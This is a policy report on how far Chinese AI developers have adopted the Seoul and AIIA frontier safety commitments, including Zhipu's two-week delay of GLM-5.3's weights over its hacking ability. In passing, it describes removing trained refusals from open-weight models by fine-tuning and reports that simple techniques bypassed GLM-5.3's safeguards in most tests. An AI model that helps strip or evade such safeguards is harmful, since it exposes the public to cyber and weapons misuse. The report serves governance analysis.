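# Uptake of frontier safety commitments by Chinese AI developers

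## What are frontier safety commitments, and which Chinese companies do they concern?

Frontier safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to manage the most severe dangers from their most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping human control. Signatories agree to test for these dangers, decide in advance how much risk is too much, and hold a model back if they cannot reduce the risk below that limit. Two sets of commitments concern Chinese developers. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that now operates abroad as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu,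 signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (the "AIIA commitments", after the industry alliance that coordinated them).

### Models, safeguards and frameworks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug software and answer questions about virology, so it may be useful to both a student and a terrorist. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

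A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of a model causing harm. Developers build some safeguards into the model itself, mainly by training it to refuse dangerous requests. They can also run filters on their own servers that check what users type and what the model answers (service-level guardrails), monitor use so they can close the accounts of abusers, and limit who gets the model at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with input from over a hundred experts, found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a fairly high rate. Because no single safeguard is dependable, developers may need several layers, so that one catches what another misses.

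A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does as a model nears that level. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives an example in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, must have stricter protections in place if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had reached such a threshold.

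### How company frameworks became a shared text

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework appeared that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and eventually from fifteen. These commitments covered product safety, security and public trust in fairly general terms. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China joined the governments' declaration.

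The company commitments made at the Seoul summit six months later drew on frameworks that three Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Zhipu signed these commitments even though the Chinese government, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the governments' declaration in Seoul.

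Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer (2025) notes that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions against reading the others' absence as lack of interest. On 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris, the British government added Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list (MLex, 2025). This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

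### What the Seoul signatories promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The full text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy.

Five paragraphs concern identifying and managing risk. Signatories commit to assessing a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. These assessments should also consider results from outside testers or governments, as appropriate. Signatories also commit to setting risk thresholds, explaining how they will keep risks within them, setting out what they will do if a threshold is breached, and continuing to invest in their ability to do all this.

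Accountability gets a single paragraph. Signatories assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work, and keep their internal governance under review.

Signatories agree to tell the public how they are carrying out their other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the information they withhold with trusted actors, including their "home government", meaning the government of the country where they are headquartered. For Zhipu, this is the Chinese government. Signatories also agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could satisfy this clause by explaining that no outsiders take part.

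A company could meet much of this with good intentions and a web page. The clauses on thresholds, non-deployment and publication are harder.

Each signatory has to define the threshold at which a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, becomes intolerable. It may base the threshold on capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. It should explain how it chose the threshold, give specific examples of situations that would exceed it, and define it precisely enough that one can tell whether a model has crossed it.

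Companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below their thresholds. The wording covers development as well as release, so in principle a company might have to stop a training run. In practice each company sets its own threshold and judges whether the remaining risk exceeds it, so a company could set its threshold high enough that the promise hardly restricts it.

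The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. This commitment is by far the easiest for outsiders to check because it has a deadline and requires a published document.

The definitions also give developers a way to avoid the commitments, which apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a strict reading, a developer whose best model is six months behind the leaders has no frontier model, and most of the text does not apply to it. How strictly to read the definition matters for Chinese companies, which supply many of the leading open models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A strict reading would defeat the commitments' purpose, since a model slightly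 behind the leaders can be just as dangerous as the leaders were a few months earlier.

### Nothing enforces the promises

The text of the Seoul commitments describes them as voluntary, sets no penalties, and gives no body the job of checking compliance. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). There was reason to ask, because four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British AI Safety Institute test models before release, but three of them had yet to provide that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

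In the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them. Since then, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union has introduced a code of practice to go with its AI Act. These duties come from legislation, and signing the Seoul commitments does not create or extend them.

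The commitments alone did not get every signatory to publish a safety framework by the deadline, the Paris summit. In December 2025, ten months after the summit, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, and none of the twelve was Chinese. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that the companies without a framework included Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as the Western companies Mistral and Inflection.

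Some published frameworks also omitted elements that Seoul required. Only nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and only nine had conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, found that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have "weak teeth", since they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Western practice is therefore an uneven standard for judging Chinese developers.

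### The Chinese developers and what they signed

Three organisations are behind much of the Chinese activity. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, has a leading role in the AIIA and announced the AIIA commitments. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, has tested Chinese models and written risk management frameworks with Chinese developers and laboratories.

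Singer judges that the AIIA commitments are similar enough to the Seoul text to have been directly inspired by it, but that they put less emphasis on red lines, the outcomes a company treats as unacceptable regardless of the benefit. The English version of the signatory list, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), translates registered company names literally, which makes some of them hard to recognize. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and "Volcano Engine" is the cloud business of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

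The table below shows the two lists alongside each company's release practices. Open weights are model parameters that the developer publishes for download. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open-weight models under increasingly permissive licences.

| Developer | Model family | Open weights? | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |
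|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Usually | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Usually | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Usually | No | Yes |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Usually | No | No |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Usually | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Some models | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Some models | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Some flagship models, since June 2025 | No | Yes |
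| 01.AI | Yi | Usually | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |

Moonshot signed neither text. This leaves a gap in coverage, because one of its Kimi models tied for first among open models in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers. The three companies that signed both texts are all start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent, which have invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, signed only the domestic text.

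### Why open weights change the problem

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, a dangerous request has to get past a filter on the request, the model's training to refuse, and then a filter on the answer. The developer can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can block it for every user at once.

People who download an open-weight model get the weights but not the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. DeepSeek acknowledges this in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026, and so assesses open release separately from its hosted service, according to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the business outlet Yicai. A developer can publish filtering software alongside a model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that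 it is trivial for anyone running the model to switch the software off.

Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. Thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, note that even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Any safeguard of this kind can be removed with enough data and effort, so the realistic aim is to make tampering require more of both. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to help most. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though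 it may reduce the model's useful abilities.

A company also cannot undo an open release, though it can open a closed model at any time. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy. Corrected versions reach only the people who choose to install them. Chinese models are widely copied. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site derived from Chinese ones.

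Open release can still be justified. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model directly and check its developer's claims, and they let hospitals or small firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need so much computing power to run and modify that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they go further than their evidence when they cite the international safety report for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Bengio and colleagues wrote this about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and whether it holds for frontier models is disputed.

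The Seoul text gives little guidance on how its commitments apply to models whose weights are published. It mentions model weights twice, both times about protecting unreleased ones, even though the first signatories included companies that publish their weights, such as Meta. For an open-weight developer, the promise not to deploy a model that poses intolerable risk is effective only until release. If a later test finds that the model has crossed a risk threshold, the developer can withdraw its own hosted version and warn people, but downloaded copies will keep working.

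## What did Zhipu promise in Seoul, and what did it publish afterwards?

In May 2024 Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. It missed the deadline, and METR still counted it among the signatories without a framework in December 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed in February 2025, had no framework by then either. In 2026 Zhipu co-wrote a risk management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. That August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. This delay is the best public evidence that Zhipu acts on some of the ideas in the Seoul commitments.

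### How Zhipu came to sign alone

Chinese representatives attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul to build a network of AI safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). The company commitments were a separate text, so a Chinese developer could sign them even though its government had not joined the agreement on institutes.

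The organisers wanted more Chinese signatories than they got. Singer reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they saw how much the commitments would need support from the world's second AI power. Singer does not name the companies or give their reasons for staying out. Zhipu was not the obvious company to represent China, since it ranked third by market share among Chinese firms selling language models to businesses. The UK government described the sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", although Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had not signed. A young company looking for foreign customers may have more to gain from signing than Alibaba or Tencent does. This is a guess, but it would fit the later signings by two more start-ups.

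Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, gave a statement for the British press release. Zhang wrote about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and said it was "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures". The statement mentioned no framework, no threshold and no circumstance in which Zhipu would hold a model back. Some other executives were more specific. Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI had adopted the year before, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, looked forward to discussing Inflection's framework in Paris. Press quotes are weak evidence, though. Despite Hoffman's statement, Inflection also had no published framework in December 2025.

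In the same press release, Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for action to follow the signatures and for thresholds that different companies and countries could use together.

One part of the promise was harder for a Chinese signatory to keep. The UK government expected companies to take advice on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments, before publishing them. British and American developers could turn to the AI safety institutes that their governments had launched in November 2023. China had no official counterpart until shortly before the Paris summit, when a consortium of eight research organisations presented itself as one. DigiChina found that the consortium named no director and that its website was only in English and had many dead links. Still, several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work, and Zhipu could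 have consulted them or a ministry. The lack of an institute might explain a delay, but not why Zhipu still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

### MiniMax and 01.AI sign three days before the deadline

The British government added MiniMax and 01.AI to its list on the Friday before the Paris summit opened on Monday. MLex describes MiniMax as a developer of character-based chatbots and multimodal models. 01.AI specialises in open models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft.

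Ten days earlier, Singer had argued that the voluntary approach would gain new momentum if more Chinese companies signed in Paris and published frameworks alongside Western ones. Two more companies signed, but neither presented a framework in Paris.

MiniMax and 01.AI had one weekend to meet the deadline, so their missing it means little. Ten months later, in December 2025, METR still found no framework from either company. METR counted only frameworks, so the companies may have described their safeguards elsewhere, such as in a technical report. Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis matched a safety result to only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu but not 01.AI, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). These developers may have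 run other tests privately.

### Did Zhipu publish a framework later?

Web and news searches turn up no safety framework that Zhipu has published on its own, in 2026 or before, but one may still exist. Zhipu could have set out thresholds, or named the staff responsible for them, in a technical report, a stock-exchange filing or an answer to an outside survey, and a search for a framework could easily miss these.

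Zhipu may also have given the Chinese government sensitive information that it has not published, which the Seoul text allows. But a company can say which risks it tests for and who decides on a release without helping an attacker or a competitor, so sensitivity would be a poor excuse for publishing no framework at all.

The framework Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI is the closest thing to the promised document. It appeared in 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and deals with open weights, which the Seoul text hardly covers. Concordia supported the commitments from the start, and its founder, Brian Tse, welcomed them in the British press release as a way to hold developers accountable. But the Seoul promise concerns what a signatory will do with its own models, so for the joint framework to fulfil it, Zhipu would have to adopt thresholds for the GLM models and commit to holding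 back any model that crosses them. Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, the page that accompanies the weights, does not mention the joint framework or any other.

The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Zhipu could once have argued that it had no frontier model and was not obliged to publish a framework. That argument was much weaker by August 2026. In its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. GLM-5.3 trailed the American models only at exploitation, which means turning a vulnerability into a working attack, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Fable 5. Zhipu could read the definition narrowly and point to that gap, but this would be an odd position for a company that advertises its model as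 a rival to the best.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In July 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, according to Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026). On 14 August, however, the company announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, warning that the model was highly capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Zhipu planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

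Meanwhile, Zhipu reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. It also said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests but still allow legitimate defensive testing, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a governance researcher at Concordia AI, reported knowing of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. Wagner is not fully independent, because Concordia has worked with Zhipu, but the claim would be easy to disprove if it were wrong.

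How far does this episode meet the Seoul commitments?

Zhipu clearly assessed at least one severe risk before it released GLM-5.3's weights. The model card gives results on three hacking benchmarks, which show a large gain over the previous model, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, less than half of GLM-5.3's score. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 29 within two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Both models have the same base model, so the whole gain came from post-training, the training that follows the first and largest round. A developer that tested for dangerous capabilities only when it had a new base model would have missed this gain.

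These results, however, measure capabilities. The card's footnotes describe the tests in detail, including the sampling temperature and the web domains the model could reach. The card gives no comparable figure for safeguards, such as how often GLM-5.3 refuses to write an attack for someone who should not have one. It also has no results on biological or chemical weapons, or on loss of human control.

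Thresholds are harder to find. Zhipu writes in *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that the company had trained the model on cyber tasks, so it intended the improvement, if not the speed. Under the Seoul text, companies are meant to set thresholds in advance, partly to prepare for this kind of surprise. If Zhipu had published a threshold, such as a score on ExploitBench, outsiders could tell whether GLM-5.3 had crossed it and what was supposed to happen next. Zhipu must have judged the model dangerous enough to delay, but it does not explain in the model card what level of risk justified a delay.

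The delay resembles a halt condition but is not quite one. Under a halt condition, the developer sets a standard for its safeguards and withholds the model until they meet it. Zhipu instead announced on the first day that the delay would last two weeks. It might have extended the delay if its tests had gone badly, but it does not seem to have committed to doing so.

Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. They are now public, and Hugging Face has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month. Any benefit from the tiered access came in those two weeks, mainly from giving defenders a head start. Zhipu's approach looks like a short version of what Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, when it gave trusted defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic, however,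 did not then publish the weights. Three days after Zhipu's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI competes with Zhipu, but Zhipu's own warning was similar.

Zhipu did name its outside testing partners. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security groups, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article calls their work "red-teaming", which usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but the results it gives are 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model found in 269 software projects. Those findings are useful to the software's maintainers and show what GLM-5.3 can do, but they don't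 show whether a criminal could talk the model into helping. The partners may have tested that too, but the article gives no results for it.

Naming these partners arguably meets part of the Seoul clause on outsiders' role in assessing risks. Published tests of the safeguards themselves have come from the United States. NIST, the American standards agency, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, another competitor.

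There is little information about accountability. The model card cites a technical report in which Zhipu credits well over a hundred people, but the card does not identify who decided on the delay or who could have extended it.

The episode also shows that a developer without its own published safety framework may still take precautions. Someone at Zhipu noticed a dangerous capability, persuaded the company to postpone a release and arranged restricted access. But outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu would do the same next time, or whether it would delay a model that was dangerous in another way, such as one unusually good at virology.

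### How the other signatories did

As a rough comparison, in METR's December 2025 tally, twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories (71%) had published frameworks, while none of the three Chinese signatories had.

Three companies are a very small sample. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three Chinese signatories would be among the eight without a framework would be about one in twenty. That is low enough to suspect a real difference, but nationality may not be what explains it. All three are start-ups with fewer staff available to write such documents than Google or Microsoft, and two of them signed nine months after most of the others. Three of the Western companies also already had frameworks before the Seoul summit.

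The non-Chinese companies' record looks weaker when judged by what their frameworks contain as well as by whether they published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds and nine had halt conditions, though not necessarily the same nine. So at most nine of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories, just over half, had published both of the things that make the Seoul commitments more than a statement of good intentions. By that standard, Zhipu was behind the average signatory at the end of 2025, although the average was not high.

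The tally is also a year old and predates both the joint framework and the GLM-5.3 delay. More signatories may have published frameworks since then, and others may have revised theirs.

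## What did seventeen Chinese companies promise in December 2024?

The seventeen companies promised to put someone in charge of safety, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about their safeguards and do safety research. They did not promise to define an intolerable risk, to hold back a model that poses one, or to publish a safety framework by a set date. In July 2025 eighteen companies reported through a CAICT website on how they were carrying out the commitments. The published summaries are too general to show what any one company does.

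### Who wrote the commitments and who signed them

According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance in industry, CAICT drafted the commitments itself and released them through the AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter, dates the launch to 24 December 2024. The archived English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), carries the date 1 December, which may simply stand for the month. It lists seventeen "first companies to sign", here under their usual names:

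- four start-ups that build large language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- six large technology groups or their subsidiaries: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's Volcano Engine
- four older AI companies: iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- the security company 360
- two state-owned telecoms businesses: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

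The seventeen companies are a much more mixed group than the Seoul signatories. Megvii became known for facial recognition and 360 for antivirus software, and neither is an obvious candidate to build a model that could help design a pathogen. The text had to be fairly general for all seventeen to sign it, which probably explains some of its omissions.

Singer recounts that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could therefore expect that some of the text might later become law, which gave it a reason to take part. CAICT also answers to a ministry, which gives the promises some weight that a purely private pledge would lack.

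Five more companies had signed by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An Xin and ZTE. That brought the total to twenty-two, and CAICT gave the same number in January 2026. The new signatories make phones, security products and telecoms equipment. None is a leading model developer, and Moonshot was still not on the list.

### The six commitments

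The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the drafters intended both meanings. Two of the six commitments deal with information security.

Under the first commitment, a company names a leader responsible for safety and sets up specialised teams to assess risks. It manages risks throughout development and deployment, and sets out how it will identify and reduce them. It also defines "realistic safety risk baselines", the closest thing to a threshold in the commitments. A baseline could mean a level of danger the company refuses to exceed, or just a minimum standard for its products.

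The Chinese wording is even looser. The phrase retained in CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) is closer to "baselines that fit practical needs", which leaves each company to decide whose needs count and who judges what fits them. CAICT released this expanded version of the commitments in July 2025 with other members of CnAISDA, the consortium of research organisations that presents itself as China's AI safety institute.

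The first commitment also covers open source. In the English version, companies "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese version ties this to release, with companies taking corresponding measures when they open-source something. The commitment does not define "appropriate", but for companies that release their weights, this is the most relevant clause in either the Chinese or the Seoul commitments, since the Seoul signatories agreed to nothing on open source.

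The second commitment is to have experts red-team models before releasing or updating them. Including updates is valuable because the commitment then also covers models like GLM-5.3, whose extra hacking skill came entirely from post-training.

For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitment does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so testers who would fail a model for giving bad medical advice might pass one that can help someone break into a power station.

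CAICT's later writing suggests that this was more than loose drafting. Its 2026 report describes red-teaming as tempting a model to leak information, evade ethical norms or cross "bottom lines and red lines", a phrase it uses mainly for legal compliance. CAICT and the AIIA also run a safety benchmark with over a million test items and more than twenty methods of attack. CAICT introduces it as a test of content safety, meaning the prevention of outputs that Chinese rules forbid. CAICT points to METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for tests of dangerous capabilities. The benchmark's 2025 edition did add a "frontier" category, so the gap may be closing.

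In the third commitment, the companies promised to write data protection policies, watch for data poisoning (adding corrupted material to the training data to change how a model behaves), and deal with it promptly. They also promised to encrypt operational data, control who can see it, and keep models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.

The fourth commitment covers the hardware and software on which AI systems run. Companies promise to monitor them, run regular penetration tests, in which authorised hackers try to break in, and prepare an emergency plan covering who does what and how the company will learn from an incident. These duties are sensible and fairly specific, but they resemble ordinary security practice at a bank and do more to protect AI systems from outside threats than to prevent those systems from causing harm.

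In the fifth commitment, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and clearly explain what a model can do, where to use it and where it falls short. They also promise to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means, so a warning in the terms of service would count.

In the sixth commitment, the signatories promise to research risks in new applications, especially agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and embodied AI such as robots. The named risks are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". This is the only commitment that comes close to addressing the worry that people might lose control of an AI system, and it includes no promise to act on the findings.

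### How this compares with Seoul

The table sets the two texts side by side. Roman numerals refer to each text's numbered paragraphs. The Seoul entries without a number come from the introduction to that text, which AGORA reproduces in full.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A safety leader and specialised teams (I) | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI) | Close match |
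| Risk assessment | Throughout development and deployment (I) | Across the life cycle, including before deployment (I) | Close match |
| Red-teaming | Before each release or update (II) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | AIIA stronger on updates, weaker on severe threats and outside testers |
| Information about models | Capabilities, uses, limitations and risks (V) | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Close match |
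| Research | Risks from agents and embodied AI, among others (VI) | Societal risks of frontier models | Close match |
| Risk limits | "Realistic" baselines (I) | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) | AIIA much weaker |
| Outside scrutiny | "Oversight of all stakeholders" (introduction) | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part (VIII) | Both weak |
| Holding a model back | Nothing | No development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold (IV) | Absent from AIIA |
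| Published framework | Nothing | Due by the Paris summit | Absent from AIIA |
| Security | Deployment infrastructure, with incident response (IV) | Unreleased model weights (III) | Different aims |
| Training and user data | Protection against poisoning and leaks (III) | Nothing | Added by AIIA |
| Open source | Appropriate safety measures (I) | Nothing | Added by AIIA |

The commitments in the upper rows are very similar, in places even in their wording. Seoul signatories commit to using AI to help address "the world's greatest challenges", and the Chinese signatories commit to helping address "the most pressing challenges faced by society". We discuss later whether this shows Western practice spreading.

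The three rows on risk limits, holding a model back and publishing a framework matter most because they depend on one another. A threshold defines when a model is too dangerous, the company promises not to deploy a model that crosses it, and the published framework lets outsiders check whether the company kept that promise. Without a threshold, the other two commitments have little effect. A company could keep all six AIIA commitments, have an excellent safety team and thorough red-teaming, establish that its new model helps amateurs make nerve agents, and still release it without breaking a promise. It would have agreed to outline measures for reducing the risk, but not to withhold the model if those measures failed.

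Singer suggests that red lines may have been left out because they could have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to show that it would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, but CAICT does not seem to have objected to the idea of red lines. Soon after the launch, it asked signatories how they evaluated risk and, according to Concordia AI, pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are both built around thresholds.

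A year later, CAICT was advising companies to decide how much frontier risk they would accept. It gave the example of OpenAI, which sorts risks into four levels and, in CAICT's summary, deploys only models at medium or below. For ordinary compliance, it used Alibaba as the example. So the drafters knew about thresholds and approved of them, but put them in the follow-up rather than in the commitments. My best guess is that they chose softer wording so that all seventeen companies would sign, though nobody involved appears to have said so.

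The AIIA commitments are harder to avoid than the Seoul commitments in two ways. They cover mid-sized Qwen models and customer service bots as well as flagship models, while the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. Seoul signatories may also withhold commercially sensitive information, whereas the AIIA transparency commitment has no stated exceptions, though it is vague enough not to need them.

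The Chinese signatories also did not adopt the smaller Seoul commitments to reward outsiders for reporting flaws and to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. These omissions matter less than they seem to, because CAICT has since built a database of AI vulnerabilities with a procedure for outsiders to contribute, and its report treats labelling AI-generated content as part of ordinary legal compliance.

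Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. That seems fair, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had not joined any comparable pledge on frontier AI before December 2024, and these commitments covered staffing, testing and disclosure. But Chinese industry had taken few earlier collective positions to compare them with, and they include nothing that would prevent a company from launching a product.

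### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the launch. According to Concordia AI, it wanted to know how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations, and it planned to compile best practices from their answers.

The results appeared in July on a website run by CAICT and the AIIA. CAICT reports that eighteen companies took part and that the site presents 43 typical practices under the six commitments. The practices include safety team structures, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response procedures.

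Eighteen out of twenty-two (82%) is a good response rate. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories (60%) had published a framework. The higher rate doesn't show that the Chinese pledge worked better, because the tasks were so different. A Seoul signatory had to write and publish its own document on thresholds, while an AIIA signatory had to send material to a friendly institute, which turned it into a short summary.

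DeepSeek was reportedly one of the eighteen signatories that took part. CAICT's report does not name them, so this is hard to confirm from the report. It is fairly likely, though, because only four signatories did not take part, which means at least thirteen of the original seventeen did.

I think a reader could check almost nothing about a particular company from the disclosures. Concordia AI, which is generally sympathetic to the project, found them "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies' practices. The main problem is that the entries, as Concordia describes them, are common practices. If the site lists red-teaming models before release, a reader learns only that some signatories do it. To check whether DeepSeek red-teamed a given model, a reader would need to know which version it tested, who did the testing, what dangers they looked for and what they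 found.

Pooling the companies' practices also hides which companies are behind. CAICT chose practices it considered typical, so the site shows only selected examples of what the group can do. The same entry could cover a company with a two-person safety team and one with a team of two hundred.

Some of the examples that CAICT gives in its own report are more concrete, and they show what signatories tend to count as safety work:

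- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into the interfaces through which customers reach its models.
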